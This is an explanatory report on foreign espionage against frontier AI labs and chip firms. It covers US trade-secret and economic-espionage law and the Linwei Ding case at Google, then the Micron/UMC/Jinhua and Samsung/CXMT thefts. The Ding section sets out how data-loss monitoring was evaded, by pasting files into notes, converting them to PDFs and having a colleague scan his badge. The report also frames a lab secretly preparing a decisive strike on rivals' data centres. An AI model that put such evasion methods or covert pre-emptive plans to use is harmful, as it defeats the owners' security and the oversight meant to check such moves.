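# Foreign espionage against frontier AI companies and chip firms, and what it implies for keeping a lab's intentions secret

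## What foreign spies can take from AI and chip firms, and how a case is proved

Foreign espionage against AI and chip companies is the covert collection of their private information by a foreign state or for its benefit. The usual targets are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, and the firms that design and manufacture the processors used for training. Suppliers are targets too, including ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines essential to chip factories. Most publicly known cases have some connection to China, but much of the argument over them is about whether that connection is to the Chinese state or only to a Chinese company.

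### Three kinds of secret

A rival state might want technical secrets, meaning non-public know-how or files, such as a chip design, the software that coordinates a training run, a factory's process for making chips, or a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run it. The state might also want to know how capable a lab's systems are, especially unreleased ones, or to learn the lab's strategic intentions, meaning what its leaders plan to do and when.

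These secrets differ greatly in how much a thief has to take, as an invented example shows. A lab has designed its own AI processor, has an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks, and plans to use that model in March to disable a foreign competitor's data centres. The processor design fills thousands of pages. A thief needs most of them, plus engineers who can read them and a factory that can build the processor, and copying that much material tends to leave traces in the lab's logs. The model's test results fit on one page. The plan fits in one sentence, which somebody could pass on in conversation without touching a computer.

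The processor design and the plan differ in more than size. Hundreds of engineers may each know a piece of the design, while perhaps a dozen people know the plan, and any of them can give away all of it. A stolen design keeps its value for years, and the new owner can check it by simulation. The sentence about March is worthless in April, and the government that receives it can't easily tell whether it is true, planted or out of date. That government would probably look for a second source, which would use up some of its warning time, the interval between learning of a plan and the lab carrying it out.

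### How the information gets out

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a company who takes its secrets or passes them on. Some insiders work for an intelligence service that recruited them with money, flattery or pressure on their relatives. Others start on their own because they want a better job or their own company abroad, and a state may get involved late or not at all. China's talent plans, government-backed programmes that recruit experts working abroad, fall between these two cases. According to the US Justice Department, participants receive salaries, research funds, lab space and other incentives in exchange for bringing research to China. When someone volunteers by applying to such a plan, counterintelligence staff, whose job is to detect and stop spying, have no recruitment pitch to notice.

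Intruders can break into a company's network from another country and copy files in bulk, without help from anyone inside the building. US prosecutors can treat this as economic espionage as well as computer crime. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021), from a grand jury in San Diego, accuses four defendants of conspiring to damage protected computers and to commit economic espionage. The law presumes them innocent. Break-ins often start with phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing also works against people outside the company, such as advisers and researchers whose inboxes hold what the lab has told them.

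A listening device picks up speech, including things that nobody has yet written down. The reported recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room is an example. Installing a device takes physical access, or the help of someone who has it. A spy who befriends, dates or does business with an executive can learn much the same things without equipment, and the executive may never realise that the other person reports to anyone. A business front is a company that looks like an ordinary customer, investor, supplier or recruiter but hides whom it serves. It gives its staff a respectable reason to ask questions.

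Break-ins and insiders with file access work well for stealing technical secrets, but meetings and friendships are better ways to learn a lab's intentions, and they leave much less evidence for an investigator to find.

U.S. law forbids only some ways of learning a competitor's secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), "improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy, and espionage "through electronic or other means". They do not include reverse engineering, independent derivation or other lawful ways of acquiring information. A foreign analyst who works out a lab's progress from its job advertisements and electricity contracts has therefore not stolen its secrets.

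### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

American prosecutors have two main charges, both of which Congress created in 1996. Trade-secret theft, in section 1832 of Title 18, is taking a company's secrets for someone else's economic benefit. Economic espionage, in section 1831, is taking them while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023) contains the text of both sections, which are compared below.

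| What prosecutors must prove | Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
| The conduct | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving it | The same |
| The benefit | Economic, for anyone other than the owner | Of any kind, for a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
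| Harm to the owner | The thief intended it or knew it would follow | No such element |
| Maximum per count for an individual | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

A court can raise the fine for either crime to twice the gain or loss, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

Both charges require a trade secret. Information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The "reasonable measures" requirement is not very demanding. The Congressional Research Service cites a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines in which a fence, a checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs were enough for a jury to find reasonable measures. Goodyear did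 not have to keep the machines secret from employees who needed them for their work.

The remaining elements of trade-secret theft concern the thief's state of mind more than the results. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant someone else to gain and was practically certain that the owner would suffer some disadvantage, but they need not show that anyone made money or that the owner lost any. There is some dispute over whether the thief must know that the material is a trade secret or only that it is proprietary, and the Justice Department's view is that knowing it is proprietary is enough. For attempts and conspiracies, the material need not be a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires in those cases that the defendant reasonably believed it was one.

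Economic espionage has fewer elements. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* requires the jury to find only that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Prosecutors have difficulty proving that the beneficiary falls into one of those categories. A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. That would include a state-owned steelmaker, but not a private start-up merely because its office is in Shanghai.

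Before his trial, lawyers for Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who copied AI chip and data-centre designs, argued that a theft is not espionage unless a foreign state sponsored or coordinated it. MLex's *Former Google engineer must face indictment for AI trade secret theft* (2025) reports the Justice Department's reply that the crime is not limited to thefts that a foreign government ordered. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria sided with the prosecutors. He reasoned that the word "espionage" in the statutory section's title does not add a requirement that the text lacks, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also did not accept that Ding had to have disclosed the secrets to anyone. It was enough that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and that benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

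That is one trial judge's reading, and it is in some tension with the Ninth Circuit's note on its model instruction for economic espionage. The note recommends using the instruction when there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", a phrase from earlier appeal rulings. The two can be reconciled, because the note is advice about when to give the instruction and is not part of the listed elements of the offense, but a higher court might still read the section more narrowly.

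Even on Chhabria's broad reading, intent is hard to prove. In the same 2025 ruling, the judge doubted that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than to profit from an opportunity it offered. After the trial, the main problem became timing. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which Chhabria pressed prosecutors on how dealings with Chinese state bodies in the autumn of 2023 could show what Ding intended when the uploads ended that April. On this view, a theft is not economic espionage if the thief thinks of selling to a government only afterwards. In August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding on all seven economic espionage counts. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order as quoted in MLex's *Former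 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand, and Ding is appealing.

A conviction for either crime doesn't establish what a government learned. Someone can be guilty of economic espionage even if no official ever saw the stolen files, because the crime doesn't require disclosure. A thief who cared only about money may also have sold the files to a ministry, even if prosecutors can't show that this was the aim of the theft.

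The two statutes cover strategic intentions poorly, so trade-secret prosecutions are a poor place to look for evidence that intentions were stolen. The definition of a trade secret includes "plans", so an unannounced product launch would very likely qualify. A decision to sabotage a competitor might not, because the definition requires economic value and the decision's value to a rival state would be strategic. If the lab were working with the US government, the plan might be classified, and prosecutors could then use the general espionage laws, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the related offences.

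### Four grades of evidence

The public evidence in these cases comes in four grades: conviction, charge, official attribution and anonymous report.

A conviction is the strongest form of proof. It means that a jury found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt after the defence had a chance to challenge the evidence, or that the defendant pleaded guilty. It covers only the elements of that crime, and it can be overturned. In January 2026 the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Seven months later the judge threw it out. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge as calling this "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won without sufficient evidence on one element. Prosecutors can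 appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, though the standard is demanding.

A charge is an accusation that prosecutors say they can prove. It often includes details such as dates and file counts, which make it easy to mistake for established fact, but some charges never reach a verdict. On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the case was dropped "with prejudice", which means prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again.

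Official attribution is a government's public judgement, ideally with a stated degree of confidence, about who was behind an operation. Agencies may draw on intercepts and informants that are never disclosed in court, so they can know more than prosecutors can prove. Outsiders usually cannot check the judgement, and the government may have diplomatic reasons for making an accusation or keeping quiet. Sanctions also require no criminal verdict. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The stated ground was trade-secret theft, so the sanctions add no proof that the Chinese government was involved.

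An anonymous report is a news story based on unnamed sources. Its reliability depends on how many sources there are, how close they were to the events, and whether the company or a government has confirmed any of the account. Even if the report is right that something happened, it can be wrong about who did it. It may still be the only evidence, since a company that finds a spy has strong reasons to keep quiet.

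For that reason, a single case can need more than one grade. Ding was convicted of the theft, but the charge that he intended to benefit the Chinese government failed.

### Whether a rival would know in time

All these cases bear on whether a lab, alone or with its government, could prepare a decisive AI-enabled step against rival development without rivals learning of it in time to react. A step is decisive if the rivals could not undo or answer it afterwards. The imaginary March attack on a competitor's data centres would be decisive if the competitor could not recover from it.

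A rival could work out a lab's plan without stealing it, by learning what the lab's unreleased model can do and guessing the rest, or by noticing that the lab had started preparing for retaliation. The warning would help only if the rival believed it and could still do something useful about it. How much time it would need depends on the response. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet might take hours and a diplomatic threat a few days, while building a comparable model could take many months.

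## The Google engineer who copied AI chip and data-centre designs

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, particularly on making machine learning run efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Google buys from another company. His job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware, software and AI models.

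Most of the public detail about how he used that access comes from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury later convicted him of theft, but the verdict doesn't confirm every date and email in the indictment, so the finer details of the timeline are still the prosecutors' account.

### A Google job and two Chinese start-ups

Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. About three weeks after the first upload, he began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that wanted to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus an annual bonus and shares. The two men may already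 have been talking for a while, but it is also possible that Ding started copying before he knew where he would take the files.

From late October 2022 to late March 2023 Ding was in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 Rongshu's chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer. By the end of May Ding had founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan planned to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips so that they act as one supercomputer. Google's own cluster management system was part of the software platform that Ding worked on. His employment agreement forbade outside work in Google's line of business, and he did not tell Google about either company.

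On 30 May 2023 Ding applied on Zhisuan's behalf to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a programme for start-ups. He cited his experience with Google's internal technology, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan, and that November Ding transferred 7 per cent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for investment. Four days later he pitched Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing. He then sent the company's group chat a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he prepared an application to a talent plan in Shanghai.

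### How the copying worked, and why Google missed it

Ding's job entitled him to read the documents he copied. He put their contents into Apple Notes on his Google-issued MacBook, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Google used a data loss prevention system to monitor certain transfers in and out of its network, and it logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and human analysts checked the data for signs of malicious activity. Google also restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding was one of those employees.

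Prosecutors wrote that the method helped Ding "evade immediate detection" but did not explain how. It probably worked because he never uploaded the original files. Monitoring software can recognise a sensitive document by its name, its confidentiality label or a digital fingerprint of the file, and text pasted into a new note has none of these. The destination may also have helped, because an upload from inside Google to a Google Cloud account looks less odd than one to an unknown server abroad. The pace may have helped too. By the government's final count, Ding uploaded an average of about 25 documents a week, which is not many for an engineer who handled such material every day.

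Google's systems logged Ding's uploads in 2022 and 2023, but nothing marked the entries as suspicious. Nobody looked at them until investigators searched his network history and found the copying.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work there and did not intend to leave. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his two companies. Google evidently accepted his explanation at first, since he kept his network access for another three weeks.

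Ding was still in China on the day he signed the affidavit, although Google's door records showed him at his office in the United States. At his request, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December. This was risky because Google's security system was designed to raise an alert when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Prosecutors do not mention such an alert. Ding may have stayed off the network on those days or concealed where he was connecting from.

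On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, so the downloads came after his affidavit swearing he had deleted everything. He gave notice by email on 26 December.

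Google learned on about 29 December that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity. The search uncovered the main body of uploads, 19 months after the first one. Investigators also saw the colleague with the badge in footage from the building's entrance. Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched the home two days later, the day before his flight. The stolen files were still in his cloud account when agents searched it the following week.

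Google detected the December uploads, but it discovered the year of copying that preceded them only after it heard about Ding's work outside the company. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft. The indictment does not state who told Google about the conference, or whether Google came across it by chance.

### The seven categories of secrets

The charges grouped the trade secrets into seven categories. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the files, so their value to someone building an AI supercomputer has to be inferred from their contents.

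| Category | Contents | Likely value to a builder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the main parts of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) | A head start on designing a competing chip |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and complete systems | Guidance on how to house and connect such chips, and what performance to expect |
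| 3 | Design of the software that manages TPUs and assigns work to them | A model for making many custom chips run one job; of limited use without similar chips |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines and systems | Guidance on building a large cluster from purchased chips |
| 5 | Design of the software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns work to them | A way to keep thousands of GPUs busy; close to what Zhisuan planned to sell |
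| 6 | Specifications for a chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes networking work off a server's main processor | Faster movement of data between machines, so that expensive chips spend less time waiting |
| 7 | Design of the networking software for the SmartNIC | The means of getting that speed in practice, including for cloud customers |

The GPU documents were probably the most useful to a company like Zhisuan, because a start-up can buy GPUs and copy the way Google connects and manages them. Google's designs covered the power supply, cooling and networking for thousands of GPUs. The TPU specifications described the chip's main processing unit, a unit for calculations in which most of the numbers are zero, the connection to memory and the links to other chips. Ding would have needed a team of chip designers and a manufacturer to benefit from the TPU specifications.

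Reuters reported that some of the TPU blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips, and to make it less dependent on Nvidia. None of the seven categories included model weights. The material would have helped a recipient build a machine for training AI models, but the recipient would still have had to train the models.

### How much Ding took

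The published counts range from 105 documents to about 14,000 pages, mostly because they measure different things. In its first indictment, in March 2024, the Justice Department counted "more than 500" confidential files in Ding's account. In the February 2025 version, it counted more than 1,000 in the same account over the same period, presumably after a fuller review. By the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

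That total covers everything confidential that Ding uploaded between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. The prosecution focused on 105 of those documents, which it said contained trade secrets. In announcing the verdict, the Justice Department referred to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, probably the length of those 105 documents at about 20 pages each. The end date also varies, because Ding's uploads to the first of his two personal accounts continued until 2 May 2023, but the charges cover trade secrets he took up to 17 April.

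### The trial and the evidence of state benefit

Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024. The first indictment charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, covering two versions of the TPU, the GPU systems and the cluster management software. The grand jury added economic espionage charges in February 2025, when it divided the material into the seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each. After an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

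Prosecutors offered several of Ding's own documents as evidence that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. In a November 2023 presentation for colleagues and investors, he cited rules on generative AI from seven Chinese government agencies and a 2017 notice from China's State Council calling for high-performance computing infrastructure. This is weak evidence on its own, because start-up founders in many countries quote government policy to persuade investors that their market will grow.

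The talent-plan application was stronger evidence that Ding intended to help China's government. He was asking a government-sponsored programme for support, and he promised that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Even so, helping China could mean helping its companies and universities as easily as its government.

The prosecution's best evidence concerned particular state bodies, of a kind that could qualify as foreign instrumentalities. A Zhisuan memo dated 14 December 2023 set out plans to sell the company's services to state-controlled entities, including government agencies and universities. According to the Justice Department, evidence at the trial also showed that Ding intended to benefit two government-controlled entities by helping one of them develop an AI supercomputer and by working on custom machine-learning chips.

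Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said of the documents, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In law, the lack of any transfer mattered only as evidence of Ding's intent. Fondo argued that for months Ding had apparently intended to do things he never did, and that prosecutors were asking the jury to speculate. He also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. The jury convicted Ding on every count.

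### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

Judge Vince Chhabria was uneasy about the espionage charges long before the trial. In April 2025 he told the lawyers that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to a jury.

After the verdict, he held two hearings, in May and June 2026. Both focused on the gap between the uploads, which ended in April 2023, and the evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies, which dated from September to December that year. Prosecutors needed to connect the two periods.

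Prosecutors first tried to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued in May that Ding had boasted of his relationships with state-controlled bodies that November, and that it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could believe he already had this in mind months earlier. At the June hearing Boome went further, saying Ding could have conceived the plan in May 2022, when the copying began. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" at the first hearing and a "real stretch" at the second.

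Prosecutors also argued that the crime had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then his plans for state customers were in writing. In May prosecutor Roland Chang called the uploads and downloads two separate instances of the same crime, but in June his colleague Molly Priedeman called them different means of committing one crime, as part of a single scheme. Judge Chhabria accepted neither description, saying that Ding had already stolen the files and that moving them did not steal them again. Courthouse News reported that he also told prosecutors they had never argued to the jury that the December downloads were a theft. Fondo agreed, and said that the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

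The indictment supports the judge on this point, because every economic espionage count covers a period ending on 17 April 2023, about eight months before the downloads.

On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to any official.

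The judge also wrote in the ruling that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding, because the prosecution's theory required a plan that he formed in 2022 and then carried out over more than a year. Ding improvised, changed companies and got a colleague to scan his badge, which makes it less likely that he had such a plan. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that a theft was for a foreign government.

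The judge's acquittal seems the better conclusion, because prosecutors cited no message or note at the hearings from before May 2023 that showed Ding thinking about Chinese state bodies. There is still a reasonable case against it. Twelve jurors heard all the evidence and inferred his earlier intentions from his later conduct, which courts often allow. Ding was also copying designs for very large computing systems, and he may well have realised early on that the likely buyers in China would include state bodies.

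### What would prove intent to benefit a government

If Ding had applied to the Shanghai talent plan in April 2022 and begun copying files in May, his promise to improve China's computing infrastructure would have given prosecutors powerful evidence of why he took them.

The Next Web noted that prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent with communications, payments or a documented relationship. In a case like Ding's, the evidence could be an email from a state-owned institute asking for TPU specifications before he copied them, or a ministry payment or draft contract with a government laboratory from the months when he was copying. If the evidence involved an institute or company, prosecutors would also have to show that the state controlled it, but not that an official gave orders.

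Prosecutors could also charge the thief with a later act. The law on economic espionage also covers possessing trade secrets known to be stolen, and Ding still had the files in the autumn of 2023, when he was interested in state customers. If prosecutors had charged him with possession during those months and argued it to the jury, they might have avoided the gap between the copying and the intent. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this charge against the person who stole the files, given how Chhabria reacted to the argument about the downloads.

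The result shows why state involvement is hard to judge from court records. If an intelligence service approached a thief only after he had copied the files, it could obtain all of them without giving prosecutors evidence of his intent at the time of the theft. There is no public evidence that this happened with Ding, but the acquittal can't rule it out.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each of the seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

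Ding was still appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In August the Justice Department did not comment on whether it would appeal the acquittal, and there is no public confirmation that it has.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They do not freeze the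 entities' assets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions.

The sanctions are an official accusation. They do not establish that MiraclePlus knew the files were stolen, because the law also covers those who merely benefit from a theft. Some of the coverage was misleading about Ding. China Money Network reported the January espionage verdict without mentioning that the judge had thrown it out in August.

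A rival government that obtained all of Ding's files would have learned a great deal about how Google builds and runs its AI data centres, but much less about what Google's leaders intended to do with them. Specifications for more than one version of the TPU give some idea of where the hardware is heading, but the seven categories contain no launch dates, board papers or discussions of strategy. Ding's access came from his job, which was to make chips work together, and there is no sign that he looked for anything else. Google took 19 months to discover the main set of uploads, but it learned of Ding's plans for Zhisuan about five weeks after he described them to a room full of investors.

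## Thefts from chipmakers: Micron, Samsung, ASML and TSMC

The files Ding copied described how Google designs its AI chips and connects them into large systems. A chip factory's most closely guarded secret is usually its manufacturing process, the sequence of several hundred steps that turns a blank silicon wafer into finished chips. Manufacturers keep documents that list the steps in order, with the machine and settings for each. In four cases, employees of chip companies took such information with them or passed it to outsiders.

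Two of the cases concern DRAM, the memory that holds data while a processor works on it. AI processors use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, so a country that can't make good DRAM will struggle to build its own AI hardware.

### Micron's process files

Micron, an Idaho company, was the only American manufacturer of DRAM in 2018 and supplied 20 to 25 per cent of the world's total. Chinese companies could not yet make advanced DRAM, and China's central government had declared DRAM a national economic priority. In January 2016 United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new company with $5.65 billion in funding from Chinese government bodies. Jinhua would provide $300 million for equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the deal. But UMC had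 no advanced DRAM technology, according to the Justice Department's 2018 indictment of both companies.

UMC later admitted how it got confidential information from Micron. It hired Stephen Chen, who had been president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. Chen then hired two of the subsidiary's engineers, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought the information with them. According to the indictment, Wang downloaded more than 900 files in his last weeks at Micron and moved them to USB drives and a personal Google account. He told Micron he was leaving for his family's business and signed a declaration that he had kept nothing.

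The indictment listed eight trade secrets. Three were complete manufacturing instructions for successive generations of DRAM, at 233, 302 and 360 pages, the last for Micron's most advanced product. Others gave the settings for implanting atoms in the silicon to form transistors, and the distances designers must leave between parts of a circuit. A 260-page document explained why Micron had changed certain steps from one generation to the next. Prosecutors put the value of the secrets to UMC and Jinhua at between $400 million and $8.75 billion. The lower figure equals the fee UMC was promised, but the range is too wide to be a useful estimate.

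UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen responded by approving two laptops kept off the company network so that staff could open the files without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. That month, Chen became president of Jinhua.

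### Why UMC pleaded guilty and Jinhua won

The 2018 indictment accused UMC, Jinhua and the three men of conspiring to commit economic espionage, among other crimes. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. In return, prosecutors dropped the conspiracy and economic espionage charges against UMC. In a statement reproduced in EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement*, UMC described the remaining offence as receiving and possessing one stolen trade secret.

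Jinhua went to trial in San Francisco in 2023 before Judge Maxine Chesney, without a jury. Its chair testified from China that the company "would never" use stolen secrets, but on cross-examination couldn't explain how an outside auditor had been able to confirm that its technology was clean, according to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. In February 2024 Chesney acquitted the company on every count, finding that prosecutors had not proved it misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reported that her written order is one page long and gives no reasons, so any explanation of the different outcomes involves some inference.

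The main difference is probably that the provable acts took place at UMC. Its employees had the files on its computers, and a UMC executive had helped them avoid the IT department. Jinhua was a customer, so prosecutors needed evidence that it had agreed to the theft or knew that the technology it was paying for was stolen. A contract to develop DRAM, approved by Taiwan's government, is not evidence of either. Jinhua's lawyers argued in a pretrial filing that the government had more than six million documents and UMC's full cooperation, yet had not identified one document or witness statement reflecting an agreement to steal. NextShark's *Chinese chipmaker to stand trial for technology theft charges* quotes that filing and reports that the judge considered Chen pivotal and said prosecutors had to prove his involvement.

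Chen, Ho and Wang never came to court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Chen's change of employer also complicated the prosecution, because most of the copying described in the indictment happened while he worked for UMC, before he became Jinhua's president.

Prosecutors did have some evidence that pointed to Jinhua more directly. They alleged in the indictment that UMC and Jinhua jointly filed five patents and a further patent application containing information the same as or very similar to Micron's, with Ho named as an inventor on each. The filings could show that both companies were using stolen material, but they could also suggest that Jinhua did not know where the material came from, since knowingly publishing stolen material under its own name would have been risky.

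In the Jinhua case, prosecutors could easily show that a government would benefit, because state bodies had created and funded the company, but they could not connect the company to the theft. The espionage case against Ding failed instead on intent to benefit a government. Jinhua's acquittal does not settle whether Micron's know-how reached its factory through UMC, since a customer can receive stolen information without knowing it.

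Taiwan's courts tried the engineers and were much more lenient on appeal. A court in Taichung first sentenced Ho to five and a half years, Wang to four and a half, and a UMC executive named Rong to six and a half, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan’s UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case* (2020). In January 2022 an appeal court vacated that judgment. It acquitted Rong, gave Ho a year and Wang six months, both suspended, and cut UMC's fine from NT$100 million to NT$20 million, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). By then UMC had settled with Micron, which did not oppose leniency. Micron settled with Jinhua in December 2023, before the American verdict.

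The US government had already done far more damage to Jinhua than a fine was likely to do. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which blocked it from buying American chipmaking equipment. The department didn't have to prove theft in court to do this. Air Freight News reported that Jinhua's $6 billion plant was then within months of full production, and that American and European suppliers and engineers left the city.

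### The Samsung recipe and CXMT

In 2016 Samsung became the first company in the world to complete an 18-nanometre DRAM process, after spending 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on its development. In 2023 ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, became the first Chinese company to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. South Korean prosecutors allege that CXMT used Samsung's process to do so. In December 2025, according to Reuters, they announced charges against ten people, five of them in custody, over technology that they said had also helped China develop high-bandwidth memory. Prosecutors had already charged at least one of the ten months earlier.

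The most detailed account is Chae Seok-won's *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's", 2026), written for the Korean news site Wikitree and drawn largely from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. In September 2016 an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on the 18-nanometre process and was about to leave Samsung, copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) gives the number of process steps as 600. Unlike Ding's uploads, handwriting creates no file transfer for security software to detect.

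CXMT had been recruiting from Samsung since at least 2015. It offered engineers at least twice their previous salary after tax, and guaranteed some up to 3 billion won (about $2 million). Chae reports that CXMT executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung, and that some Korean recruits joined on paper through a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei via other cities. These precautions suggest the people involved expected trouble, although hiring a competitor's staff discreetly is not itself a crime.

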